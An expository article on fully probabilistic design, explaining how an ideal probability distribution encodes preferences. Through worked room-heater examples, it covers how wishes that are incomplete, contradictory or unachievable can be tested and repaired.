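# Choosing an ideal distribution when preferences are incomplete, contradictory or unachievable

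## What an ideal distribution is and how a strategy follows from it

Fully probabilistic design is a theory of decision making under uncertainty. It expresses a person's goal as a probability distribution, called the ideal distribution, over every course of events that the person's decisions could lead to. The distribution is high on the courses of events the person wants, low on those the person would rather avoid, and zero on those the person forbids. The best strategy is the one whose results come closest to the ideal distribution. Miroslav Kárný, of the Institute of Information Theory and Automation in Prague, proposed the theory in 1996 and has since developed it with colleagues.

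Using the theory requires an ideal distribution, but people rarely have one. Their preferences leave most of it unspecified, sometimes contradict each other, and sometimes call for results that no available action can bring about. Choosing a sensible ideal despite these problems requires knowing how the theory uses it.

### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a controller either leaves a room heater off or switches it on once an hour, and at the end of each hour the room is cold, comfortable or hot. A behaviour is the full record of actions and outcomes over the period that the decision problem covers. Over one hour the heater has six possible behaviours (off and cold, off and comfortable, and so on). Over a day it has 6²⁴, nearly five billion billion, which is too many to list, so a distribution over behaviours has to be specified in pieces.

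The environment model gives the probability of each outcome, given the action taken and the present state. With the heater off, the room ends up cold with probability 0.6, comfortable with 0.3 and hot with 0.1. With the heater on, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. For simplicity, they do not depend on how warm the room was before. The strategy is a rule, possibly randomised, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The decision maker can change the strategy but not the environment model. The probability of a behaviour is the product of the strategy's and the model's probabilities over all its steps. If the strategy turns the heater on with probability 0.65, "on and comfortable" has probability 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. A distribution over behaviours is achievable if some available strategy produces it.

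The ideal distribution is likewise a product of two parts, as Kárný and Siváková set out in *Agent's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*. The ideal environment model describes the outcomes the person would like to follow each action, and the ideal action rule describes how the person would like actions to be chosen. Suppose the person wants the following outcomes, whichever action leads to them.

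| | Cold | Comfortable | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Heater on | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ideal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

No strategy reaches this ideal. Comfort occurs 30% of the time with the heater off and 60% with it on, so every mixture of the two falls short of 80%. Quinn, Kárný and Guy (2016) write in *Fully probabilistic design of hierarchical Bayesian models* that the ideal usually lies outside the set of possible distributions and serves as a zero point for ranking them.

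### Measuring closeness

The ranking uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over behaviours b, it is

D(p||q) = Σ p(b) ln( p(b) / q(b) ),

the average of ln(p/q) when the behaviours follow p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(p||q) and D(q||p) generally differ.

Fully probabilistic design searches for the achievable distribution that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the achievable distribution as the first argument and the fixed ideal as the second. Quinn and colleagues distinguish this from approximating a known distribution by a simpler one, where the known distribution is the fixed first argument and the search is over the second.

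Because the divergence takes the two distributions in this order, an ideal probability of zero can make it infinite. Suppose the person forbids a hot room by setting its ideal probability q to 0. Switching the heater on makes the room hot with probability 0.3, which adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/q) to the divergence. That term is 0.33 when q is 0.1, 1.71 when q is a thousandth and 3.78 when q is a millionth. It grows without limit as q shrinks, and at q = 0 the divergence is infinite. Leaving the heater off also gives an infinite divergence, because the room still becomes hot with probability 0.1. Every strategy therefore scores infinity, so the ideal can't be used to rank them.

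*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same effect in a related problem, where the target gives zero probability to all invalid outputs but every policy in a certain family gives them some. As the policies approach the target in several senses, with even D(target||policy) going to zero, D(policy||target) stays infinite. The paper concludes that D(policy||target) is not a usable objective for comparing distributions that are not already fully valid. Quinn and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the ideal gives some probability to everything that can happen.

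Giving an action zero probability is different, because a strategy can avoid that action. Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, point out that the best strategy never uses an action to which the ideal action rule gives zero probability, so a designer can build hard limits on actions into the ideal.

### The best strategy for one step

For a single decision the best strategy has an explicit formula. Write r(a) for the probability that a strategy gives to action a, rᴵ(a) for the ideal probability of that action, and d(a) for the divergence of the modelled outcomes of a from the ideal outcomes. The best strategy is

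rᴼ(a) = rᴵ(a) exp(−d(a)) / h, where h = Σ rᴵ(a) exp(−d(a)).

It starts from the ideal action probabilities, marks each action down according to how far its outcomes lie from the wanted ones, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the heater,

d(off) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.781,

d(on) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.157.

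Suppose the person has no preference about the actions and expresses this by giving each an ideal probability of one half. The weight for off is then ½ × exp(−0.781) = 0.229, and the weight for on is ½ × exp(−0.157) = 0.427. Their sum, h, is 0.656, so the best strategy is to heat with probability 0.427/0.656, or about 65% of the time. The room ends up cold, comfortable and hot with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.23.

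The proof starts from the total divergence of a strategy r, which is the average, under r, of ln(r(a)/rᴵ(a)) + d(a). Adding and subtracting ln h turns this into D(r||rᴼ) − ln h. Only the first term depends on the strategy, and it is zero exactly when r equals rᴼ. The smallest possible total divergence is therefore −ln h, which is 0.421 for the heater. Choosing by a fair coin would give 0.469, and heating every time would give 0.850.

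That last figure may look odd, since heating has by far the better outcomes. But under the formula, an ideal probability of one half for each action expresses a preference for variety, so always heating adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the divergence. A designer who has no preference about actions can instead use what Kárný and Molnárová (2025), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, call "leave to the fate". The designer sets the ideal action rule equal to whatever rule the optimisation arrives at, so that the actions drop out of the comparison. The best strategy is then to keep the heater always on, and the remaining divergence is just d(on), 0.157. Both ideals can be meant to express "no wish about actions", but the first gives a controller that heats two hours in three and the second gives one that heats without a break.

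### Many steps

When decisions follow one another, an action counts for its own outcome and for the position in which it leaves the decision maker. A function h, now with one value for each state, carries this information backwards from the end of the period. At the end no consequences remain, so h equals 1 everywhere. The calculation then repeats for each earlier step, from the last to the first. For a present state s and possible next states s′, with m for the environment model and mᴵ for its ideal counterpart, it runs

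d(a, s) = Σ m(s′|a, s) ln( m(s′|a, s) / [h(s′) mᴵ(s′|a, s)] ),

h(s) = Σ rᴵ(a|s) exp(−d(a, s)),

rᴼ(a|s) = rᴵ(a|s) exp(−d(a, s)) / h(s).

The only change from the one-step case is the h(s′) inside the logarithm. It adds the average of −ln h(s′) to d, where −ln h(s′) is the least divergence the decision maker can still achieve after reaching s′. When this divergence is large, h(s′) is small, and actions that lead to s′ become less attractive. For the initial state, −ln h is the divergence of the whole plan.

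If the heater runs for two hours under the figures above, h after the first hour is 0.656 in every state. This adds the same 0.421 to both actions, so the strategy does not change. Suppose the designer then adds a safety rule never to heat a hot room, by giving "off" an ideal probability of 1 whenever the room is hot. In the second hour, h becomes exp(−0.781) = 0.458 for the hot state, against 0.656 for the other two. Heating in the first hour leads to a hot room three times as often as not heating, which is now a drawback. Starting from a cold room, d rises to 1.238 for off and 0.686 for on, and the probability of heating in the first hour falls from 65% to 63%. The divergence of the two-hour plan is 0.924, compared with 0.842 without the rule.

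Engineers call this backward calculation dynamic programming. In the usual version, each step includes a minimisation over actions, which may have no explicit solution. Here the formula for rᴼ gives the solution explicitly, so only averaging remains. This helps, but Kárný and Guy concede that with continuous variables the remaining integrals are simpler "but still very hard", and they name computational complexity as the main obstacle. They also cover the case in which the decision maker never observes the state directly and must estimate it from the record so far.

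### How this differs from maximising utility

The standard theory expresses a goal as a utility function, which scores how good each behaviour is, or as a loss function, which scores how bad it is. The best strategy has the highest average utility or the lowest average loss. If comfort has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, heating has an average utility of 0.6 and not heating 0.3, so the controller always heats.

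An ideal distribution specifies how often each outcome should happen, so a strategy can diverge from it by producing even a good outcome too often. Suppose the heater had a third setting, a thermostat that makes the room comfortable with certainty. The utility function would rank this setting best. But its divergence from the ideal is ln(1/0.8) = 0.223, which is worse than the 0.157 of the "on" setting, because in the ideal the room is cold one time in ten and hot one time in ten, and the thermostat never produces either outcome. Someone who wants as much comfort as possible has chosen the wrong ideal and should move the 0.8 close to 1. With ideal probabilities of 0.01 for cold, 0.98 for comfortable and 0.01 for hot, the thermostat's divergence drops to 0.020 and that of "on" rises to 0.956.

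Kárný (2013), in *Automated Preference Elicitation for Decision Making*, gives two reasons for expressing a goal as a probability distribution. First, knowledge about the world already comes as probabilities, so a goal in the same form can use the same tools for learning from data. Second, probability theory has established rules for building a joint distribution from parts, while standard theory has no unambiguous rule for combining preferences about single attributes into one overall utility. Practitioners often assume that the attributes contribute independently, which in most applications they do not. Kárný and Guy (2010), in *Sharing of Knowledge and Preferences among Imperfect Bayesian Participants*, add that any goal expressed as a loss function can also be expressed as an ideal distribution. Any loss function has a best strategy, that strategy produces some distribution over behaviours,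 and this distribution can serve as the ideal. As a method for choosing an ideal this is circular, since one must first find the best strategy to obtain the distribution.

The exact relation between losses and ideals is more complicated, and Kárný and Molnárová work it out. Under "leave to the fate", the design problem reduces to minimising expected loss, where the loss of each step is ln(m/mᴵ). Going from a loss function to an ideal is harder. A designer could take the environment model, weight each outcome by exp(−loss), rescale, and use the result as the ideal environment model. But the rescaling factor differs between actions and enters the objective, so it can change which action is chosen. If the heater example has a loss of 0.5 whenever the room is not comfortable, the expected loss is 0.35 for off and 0.20 for on, so heating is better. With the naive ideal, however, the divergences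 are 0.0278 for off and 0.0288 for on, so the heater stays off.

The ideal distribution can be built by weighting whole behaviours, actions included, by exp(−loss/λ), where λ is a small positive number. As λ shrinks towards zero, the expected loss of the resulting strategy approaches the minimum. If discomfort has a loss of 1 and the weights are applied to the environment model with even odds on the actions, the heater is on 57% of the time at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 0.1 and practically always at λ = 0.01. Fully probabilistic design can therefore approximate any expected-loss problem with a finite solution. Expected-loss minimisation cannot reproduce every fully probabilistic design, because the design formula normally calls for randomising, and an expected-loss problem with a single best action in each state never does.

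### Origins and axioms

The theory began as a way to save computation. Kárný (1996), in *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, observed that minimising expected loss was attractive in principle but usually required too much computation for systems with random disturbances. Replacing the loss with a divergence from the desired behaviour gave simpler equations and an explicit, randomised controller. As a check, Kárný applied the method to linear systems with Gaussian noise and obtained a controller determined by a discrete-time Riccati equation, the kind of equation control engineers already solve for such systems. Kárný and Guy's 2006 paper extended the solution to general systems with hidden states.

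Fully probabilistic design was developed before its axiomatic justification. *Fully Probabilistic Design* (Kárný, 2007) found that no existing axiom system for decision making fitted situations in which actions change the distributions, and offered a first "engineering attempt" to fill the gap. *Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design* (Kárný and Kroupa, 2012) still called the motivation mostly heuristic. It supplied axioms and showed that the theory properly extends standard Bayesian decision making, in which beliefs are probabilities and the best strategy minimises expected loss. *Axiomatisation of Fully Probabilistic Design Revisited* (Kárný, 2020) refined the axioms further.

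The axioms have to justify using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rather than another, to measure closeness to the ideal. According to Kárný and Molnárová, the deciding requirement is that solving two unrelated decision problems together should not make their strategies depend on each other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence meets this requirement because the total for two independent problems is the sum of their separate divergences, and it is the only member of a broad family of measures, the f-divergences, that does. The justification depends on that requirement, and where a designer never combines unrelated problems, Kárný and Molnárová allow other divergences and leave the choice to the designer. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) restates the standard solution, in which backward induction gives a unique optimum. It also notes that writers on fully probabilistic design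 sometimes call the ideal a reference probability, while neuroscientists know it as a generative model.

KL control, a close relative of fully probabilistic design, arose independently. Its controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains. It minimises a cost for each state plus the divergence of its choice from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves when nobody acts. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) rewrote such problems as the minimisation of a single divergence, so that probabilistic inference methods can find approximate solutions. The second argument of that divergence is the passive dynamics weighted by exp(−cost). Kárný and Siváková note that taking this distribution as the ideal makes KL control a special case of fully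 probabilistic design. KL control starts from the passive dynamics and a cost, whereas fully probabilistic design requires somebody to describe the wanted behaviour itself.

### The missing input

Everything so far takes the ideal distribution as given. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) likewise describes the 1996 approach as starting with a prescribed distribution over trajectories and looking for policies that match it. Kárný and Guy's 2010 presentation lists the ideal among the things that must be specified before design can start, along with the variables, the available strategies and the environment model. It also notes that users can offer only preferences, expressed in the terms of their own field.

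The number of values needed to specify an ideal distribution grows quickly with the number of states and actions. Kárný and Siváková tested their methods on a simulated system with 15 states and 7 actions. A complete ideal for this system, even one that stays the same over time, has 1,560 free numbers: for each state, 14 for the outcomes of each action and 6 for the choice of action. The wish in their first experiment was only to be in state 7.

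The heater example has a smaller version of the same problem. A person who says "comfortable about 80% of the time" has specified the 0.8 but not how to divide the other 0.2 between cold and hot. An even split gave the strategy that heats 65% of the time. If the ideal has 0.15 for cold and 0.05 for hot, the strategy heats 57% of the time, and swapping those two numbers raises this to 74%. All three ideals belong to the set of candidates that agree with the wish, and the person gave no basis for choosing among them.

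## Turning stated wishes into a set of candidate distributions

The candidate set contains every ideal distribution compatible with the wishes a person has stated. To find it, a designer lists the attributes the person cares about, such as temperature and heater use, and asks for wishes about each. The designer then writes each answer as an equation or inequality that the ideal distribution must satisfy. Before choosing a distribution from the set, the designer has to check whether the set contains any and whether some strategy can produce one of them.

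### Writing wishes as constraints

For one hour of heating, an ideal distribution q consists of six probabilities, one for each behaviour. The total probability of comfort is q(comfortable) = q(off, comfortable) + q(on, comfortable), and the totals for the other outcomes and for the actions are defined similarly. If cold means 16 degrees, comfortable 21 and hot 26, the usual kinds of wish become the following constraints.

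| Wish | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "I want the room comfortable" | q(comfortable) > 0.5 |
| "Comfortable at least 70% of the time" | q(comfortable) ≥ 0.7 |
| "21 degrees on average" | 16 q(cold) + 21 q(comfortable) + 26 q(hot) = 21 |
| "Never hot" | q(hot) = 0 |
| "Cold rather than hot" | q(cold) > q(hot) |
| "If the heater runs, comfortable nine times in ten" | q(on, comfortable) ≥ 0.9 q(on) |

The first wish contains no number, so the designer has to interpret it. Kárný takes a desired set of values to be more desirable than everything outside it, and reads "more desirable" as "more probable", which gives the 0.5. This is a mild demand with three outcomes, but in a system with 15 states, a person who wants state 7 would be asking for it to occur more often than the other 14 combined. Kárný and Siváková instead read the wish as a request for the highest probability the environment model allows.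 This reading can't rule out every candidate, but it makes the request depend on the equipment, so a better heater would mean a higher requested probability of comfort.

A wish about an average constrains the distribution less than it seems to. Kárný's seminar slides, *Fully Probabilistic Design and Preference Elicitation*, express such a wish as a condition on the expected value of one output. For the heater, the condition holds whenever cold and hot are equally likely, so it allows an ideal in which the room is cold half the time, hot half the time and never comfortable. A person who cares about comfort should state a minimum probability that the room is comfortable.

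Actions that nobody mentions need a constraint too. Kárný and Siváková require every allowed action to have a positive ideal probability, because otherwise the designer could forbid one by accident.

All the constraints in the table are linear, meaning that each only compares sums of multiples of the six numbers. If two ideals satisfy them, so does any mixture of the two, and standard software can search the set efficiently. A wish such as "either nearly always comfortable or nearly always off" is not linear, so the designer has to treat each alternative as a separate candidate set.

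### Asking about one attribute at a time

Kárný asks for the desired values of each attribute separately, because people "can rarely go beyond pair-wise comparison". People give unstable answers when asked to trade one attribute against another. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and the other partially for $250,000 a year. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and were asked what figure would make the two equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

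Cailloux and Destercke argue that such shifts are systematic, since people's answers move in a predictable direction when only the wording or form of the question changes. A designer could average out random shifts and still treat each person as having a definite preference, but on this account the person has no settled preference between some of the options. That is a reason, when choosing an ideal distribution, to record a range where a person is unsure of a number and to accept the larger candidate set that results.

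Experience also affects the answers. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) proposes asking householders to compare two conditions of the home. In its model, the difficulty of a comparison depends on how much experience the householder has had of both conditions, and how recently. It is therefore better to ask about a hot room in summer than in winter.

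Asking about each attribute separately misses wishes about combinations. Kárný gives an example with two decisions and two attributes, each of which can turn out well or badly. Under the first decision, each attribute turns out well with probability 0.45, and both do with probability 0.40. Under the second, each turns out well with probability 0.60, and both do with probability 0.30. Someone who wants each attribute to be good more often than not should take the second decision, and someone who needs both to be good at once should take the first. Both people would name the same desired values, so a designer who suspects that the combination matters has to ask about it directly.

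### What the wishes leave open

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities of one attribute on its own, while a joint distribution gives the probability of every combination. A joint distribution determines its marginals, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. Suppose a person wants the room cold, comfortable and hot with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the heater on half the time. These wishes fix both marginals but leave two of the six joint probabilities free. Each of the following ideals satisfies them.

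| | Outcomes when off (cold, comfortable, hot) | Outcomes when on (cold, comfortable, hot) | Best strategy heats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcomes either way | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 65% |
| More comfort when off | 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.68, 0.16 | 79% |
| More comfort when on | 0.16, 0.68, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | 52% |

Perhaps surprisingly, the ideal in the last row, which links comfort to heating, produces the least heating. In that ideal, heating brings comfort 92% of the time, but the real heater does so 60% of the time. Heating therefore diverges further from this ideal than from the other two, so the strategy uses it less.

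As attributes are added, the marginals quickly leave more of the joint distribution undetermined. With five attributes of four values each, the marginals contain 15 free numbers and the joint distribution 1,023. Kárný refers to copula theory, the branch of statistics that studies how marginals combine into joint distributions, for the general result that marginals do not determine the joint.

People may not mention an attribute because they are indifferent to it, and then the designer doesn't need to fill in a preference. Kárný's slides describe a car whose driver cares about fuel consumption and speed but has no reason to penalise any particular torque or engine speed. Kárný lets these "uninteresting" outputs cancel out of the comparison with the ideal, so they don't affect the choice of action. The designer has to find out whether a person who didn't mention an attribute is indifferent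 to it or forgot it.

### Testing for contradictory wishes

Wishes are contradictory if no probability distribution can meet them all, which leaves the candidate set empty. Suppose the person wants the room comfortable at least 70% of the time and hot at least 40% of the time. The room can't be both at once, so the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 110%, which is impossible.

Contradictions among more wishes are harder to spot. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while the data show each gene in 60% of patients. The belief implies an average of at least two genes per patient, but the data imply 1.8. The general test is to assign an unknown probability to every possible case, write each statement as a linear constraint on those probabilities,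 and use linear programming to look for a solution. Any solution proves that the statements are consistent.

If no distribution satisfies all the stated wishes, this can be proved with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the heater example, a ticket that returns 1 if the room is comfortable costs 0.70, and a ticket that returns 1 if it is hot costs 0.40. Together they cost 1.10 and return at most 1, so the buyer loses at least 0.10. A designer can use these bets to show the person which wishes clash and by how much, without anyone having to place them.

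The test can take a lot of computation when there are many cases. Finger notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. However, if k stated probabilities are consistent, some solution gives positive probability to at most k + 1 cases, and practical algorithms add cases one by one as needed. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) proves that the test is tractable when the attributes are only loosely linked. The method gives each small group of linked attributes its own distribution and requires the distributions of overlapping groups to agree on the attributes they share.

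If the wishes about each single attribute are consistent, wishes about the marginals of different attributes never contradict each other, because the designer can pick a suitable marginal for each attribute and multiply them together. Contradictions therefore come from several wishes about one attribute, as with "comfortable" and "hot", or from wishes about combinations of attributes. Kárný uses such a product of marginals to show that the candidate set in the 2013 method is not empty.

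### Testing for unachievable wishes

Once the designer knows that candidates exist, they check whether any strategy can produce one. For a single hour, this adds the condition q(a, s) = q(a) m(s|a) to the linear program, which makes the outcomes of each action follow the environment model m. If the heater is on with probability x, the room is then comfortable with probability 0.3 + 0.3x.

The wish "comfortable at least half the time" requires 0.3 + 0.3x ≥ 0.5, so every strategy that heats at least two thirds of the time fulfils it. Many candidates fit and some are achievable, so the only remaining step is to choose among them by minimum-divergence selection.

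That choice affects whether the person gets the wish. The ideal with 80% comfort and even odds on the actions is also a candidate, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. The best strategy for that ideal heats 65% of the time and makes the room comfortable 49.5% of the time, just short of the wish. If the designer instead chooses the distribution produced by heating 70% of the time, the best strategy reproduces it exactly, and the room is comfortable 51% of the time. The constraints apply to the ideal, so the resulting behaviour is certain to satisfy them only when the ideal is achievable.

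Now suppose the person adds "off at least 80% of the time". Candidate distributions still exist, such as one where the heater is off with probability 0.8 and the room is cold, comfortable or hot with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whatever the action. But x can now be at most 0.2, so the probability of comfort is at most 0.36, and no strategy meets both wishes even though they don't contradict each other.

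Fully probabilistic design would still return a strategy for this candidate. The strategy leaves the heater off 76% of the time and makes the room comfortable 37% of the time, so it misses both wishes. Its divergence of 0.235 from the ideal doesn't clearly indicate a problem, because the ideal with 80% comfort had a higher divergence, 0.421, even though the wish for comfort half the time was achievable. Only the separate test shows that the person has asked for too much. "Never hot" is worse, because it makes every strategy's divergence infinite.

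Asking about each attribute separately is likely to produce wishes that no single decision can satisfy together. Kárný first tried to build the ideal by giving each attribute the best marginal that any decision could provide. Different attributes generally needed different decisions, so no single decision could attain the whole ideal, and Kárný abandoned the method.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) solves the general version of this test. Given several properties and a minimum probability for each, its algorithm decides whether one strategy meets all the minimums and, if so, constructs it. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment model. In the paper's introductory example, one action reaches a first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches a second, while another action reaches each target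 with probability 0.5. No single action gives at least 0.55 for the first target and 0.25 for the second, but tossing a fair coin between these two does. A test limited to strategies without randomisation would wrongly classify those wishes as unachievable. Strategies may also need to remember earlier events, and a designer can handle this by including the relevant history in the state.

When behaviour spans many steps, the designer can avoid listing every whole behaviour. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) instead uses the probability of each state and action at each step, called an occupancy measure. These probabilities must start from the initial state, and the probability of being in a state must equal the total flowing into it from the step before. The sets of numbers that meet these linear conditions are exactly those that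 randomised strategies can produce. To recover the strategy, the designer divides the probability of each state and action by the total for that state. A day of heating then takes 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 numbers instead of nearly five billion billion behaviours. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the corresponding linear constraints for problems without a fixed end, where later steps count for less.

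### Why the two faults need separate treatment

The literature on fully probabilistic design tends to treat contradictory preferences and unachievable goals as the same fault. In *Experiments with the User's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, Siváková and Kárný give both as reasons why the candidate set may be empty. But an unachievable goal empties the set only if the designer allows only achievable ideals. They also say that a preference for state 6 and a preference for action 4 "contradict" in one of their heating simulations. These wishes concern different attributes, so a joint distribution can express both. The conflict comes from the simulated system, where actions around 2 lead to state 6.

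Changing the environment can make unachievable wishes achievable, but it can't resolve a contradiction. If better insulation raised the chance of comfort with the heater off from 0.3 to 0.475, the room could be comfortable half the time overall with the heater off 80% of the time. No equipment could make a room comfortable 70% of the time and hot 40% of the time, and no new data could show that this is possible, so the person has to give up part of one of those wishes. A finding that wishes are unachievable also depends on the environment model, so the designer should repeat the test when new data change the model.

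Robot engineers separate the two. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot can't fulfil it in any environment, and unrealizable if some permitted environment can prevent the robot from fulfilling it, for example by closing a door. The test for unrealizability assumes the worst case, whereas the heater test uses known probabilities. For either fault, they look for a minimal core, which is a group of demands that can't be met together but could be if any one were dropped. In one example, a robot must reach a goal, stay out of a certain room whenever it senses a person, and keep its camera on. The minimal core leaves out the camera demand because it plays no part in the failure.

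The same search works for the heater. Suppose the person wants comfort at least half the time, the heater off at least 80% of the time, and a hot room at most 30% of the time. Dropping the limit on hot rooms doesn't help, because every strategy meets it. Dropping either of the other two makes the remaining wishes achievable. Those two therefore form the core, and the designer needs to ask the person only about them.

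## Repairing wishes that contradict one another

When the candidate set is empty, the designer has to change at least one wish. The earlier demands for a room that is comfortable at least 70% of the time and hot at least 40% of the time add up to 110%. The designer can lower both by the same amount, rank them and keep the higher-ranked one intact, or turn each wish into its own distribution and average the results.

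| Repair | Cold | Comfortable | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax both equally | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Put comfort first | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete each wish and average | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.275 |

The first two repairs give a cold room zero probability. In this theory, that means forbidding it, even though neither wish is about cold. The average doesn't forbid anything, but it satisfies neither wish.

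### Relaxing the demands

The argument for relaxing a wish instead of deleting it is that a weakened wish still carries information. De Bona, Finger and colleagues (2016), in *Consolidating Probabilistic Knowledge Bases via Belief Contraction*, consider a traveller who reads that the chance of rain is at least 60% and hears from a friend that it is at most 30%. Classical theories of belief change restore consistency by deleting statements. De Bona and colleagues instead loosen the bounds only as far as necessary. If the designer deleted the wish for a hot room, the ideal could make the room hot 1% of the time, although the person asked for 40%.

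A relaxation is minimal if the designer can't move any bound back towards its original value without restoring the contradiction. The heater example has infinitely many minimal relaxations. The bound on comfort can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, and the bound on hot is set to the remaining probability. Each relaxation lowers the two bounds by 0.1 in total, so minimising the total change doesn't determine which one to choose. Thimm (2012), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, uses this minimum total to measure how inconsistent a set of statements is, and notes that more than one set of changes can achieve it.

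Minimising the sum of the squared changes gives a single repair, in which each bound falls by 0.05, because one large cut adds more to the sum than two small ones with the same total. De Bona and colleagues report that squares, or any higher finite power, always give a single answer for unconditional wishes such as these. Conditional wishes, such as "if the heater runs, comfortable nine times in ten", can still have several equally close repairs.

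Potyka and Thimm, in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization*, find all the distributions that violate the demands least, then take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. With squared violations, this again gives 0, 0.65 and 0.35. With total violation, it gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because that is the most even of the tied distributions. The whole cut then comes out of comfort, although the person never said that hot mattered more.

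The method always gives a unique answer, even for conditional wishes, because it multiplies the violation of a conditional wish by the probability of its condition. As a side effect, a wish about what happens when a heater runs has little influence on the answer if the heater seldom runs.

The ideal gives cold zero probability because the relaxation stops as soon as the demands add up to 1, which leaves nothing for any other outcome. Since the real room is cold at least 10% of the time, every strategy has infinite divergence from this ideal. A designer can avoid this by reserving some probability for cold beforehand, but the resulting strategy depends on how much is reserved. With even odds on the actions, a reserve of 0.01, taken equally from the other two outcomes, gives a strategy that heats 88% of the time, while a reserve of 0.001 gives 96%. The designer can also relax the wishes further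 than consistency requires. If both bounds fall by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.3, the room may be cold 10% of the time, and a heater that never stops meets both relaxed wishes.

### Ranking the demands

Ranking suits a person who knows which wish matters more but can't say by how much. The designer meets the first wish in full, then as much of the second as the first allows, and so on down the list. Putting comfort first gives 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and putting hot first gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Wishes about states and wishes about actions don't contradict each other in this way, so for those the designer uses a numerical weight w instead of a ranking.

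The drawback is that the smallest part of the first wish outranks all of the second. If the person had asked for comfort at least 95% of the time, the room could be hot at most 5% of the time, and the designer would not give up one percentage point of comfort for any gain in the other wish. Potyka and Thimm include "non-dictatorship" among their requirements for a good repair, meaning that no substantive statement should be immune to change in every possible conflict. A rule that always puts comfort first fails this requirement. Such immunity is probably right for a safety limit but probably wrong for a taste for warm evenings.

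### Averaging completed wishes

Averaging can be derived within fully probabilistic design. In *Sharing of knowledge and preferences among imperfect Bayesian decision makers*, Kárný and Guy consider incompatible conditions on a distribution. They propose treating compatible groups of conditions separately, for instance one condition at a time, and then combining the resulting distributions.

The designer first completes each wish separately. Starting from a guess, here one third for each outcome, the designer finds the distribution that meets the wish with the least divergence from that guess. For comfort this is 0.15, 0.7, 0.15, since nothing in the wish favours cold over hot. For the hot room it is 0.3, 0.3, 0.4.

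Call the completed distributions f₁ and f₂ and the unknown compromise f. Kárný and Guy require f to be a good approximation of each, so D(fₖ||f) must on average stay below a bound βₖ. As usual in approximation, the known distribution comes first in the divergence. Since f is unknown, they look for a distribution F over possible compromises, and choose the F closest to a prior guess F₀ that respects the bounds. Each bound contributes a multiplier λₖ, which is zero if the bound has no effect. The solution is

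F(f) ∝ F₀(f) Π f(b)^ρ(b), where ρ(b) = Σ λₖ fₖ(b),

with the product running over the behaviours b. The powers appear because the only part of D(fₖ||f) that depends on f is −Σ fₖ(b) ln f(b), and the minimisation puts this part into an exponential.

If F₀ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probabilities, then F belongs to the same family. The prior guess has a positive parameter ν₀(b) for each behaviour, which acts like a count of earlier observations, and the solution adds ρ(b) to it. The mean of F serves as the compromise:

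f̂(b) = (ν₀(b) + Σ λₖ fₖ(b)) / (Σ ν₀(b) + Σ λₖ).

This is a weighted average of the prior guess and the completed wishes. With equal multipliers and negligible weight on the prior guess, it gives the 0.225, 0.5 and 0.275 in the table. If a flat prior guess has the same weight as one wish, the values become about 0.26, 0.44 and 0.29.

A shorter argument also leads to the average. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) proves that the weighted arithmetic mean of several distributions fₖ is the distribution f that minimizes the weighted sum of the divergences D(fₖ||f). For the heater, the average lies at a divergence of 0.084 from one completed wish and 0.083 from the other. No distribution lies within 0.08 of both, so a designer who sets both bounds that low has again asked for something impossible. Averaging never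 forbids cold here because both completed wishes give cold some probability. With the arguments in this order, a compromise that gave cold no probability would have infinite divergence from each wish.

One of three objections to the average is that it sets a target below what the equipment can deliver. A heater that never stops makes the room comfortable 60% of the time and hot 30% of the time, which is closer to both wishes than the averaged ideal is. The best strategy for that ideal runs the heater only 57% of the time, which makes the room comfortable 47% of the time and hot 21% of the time.

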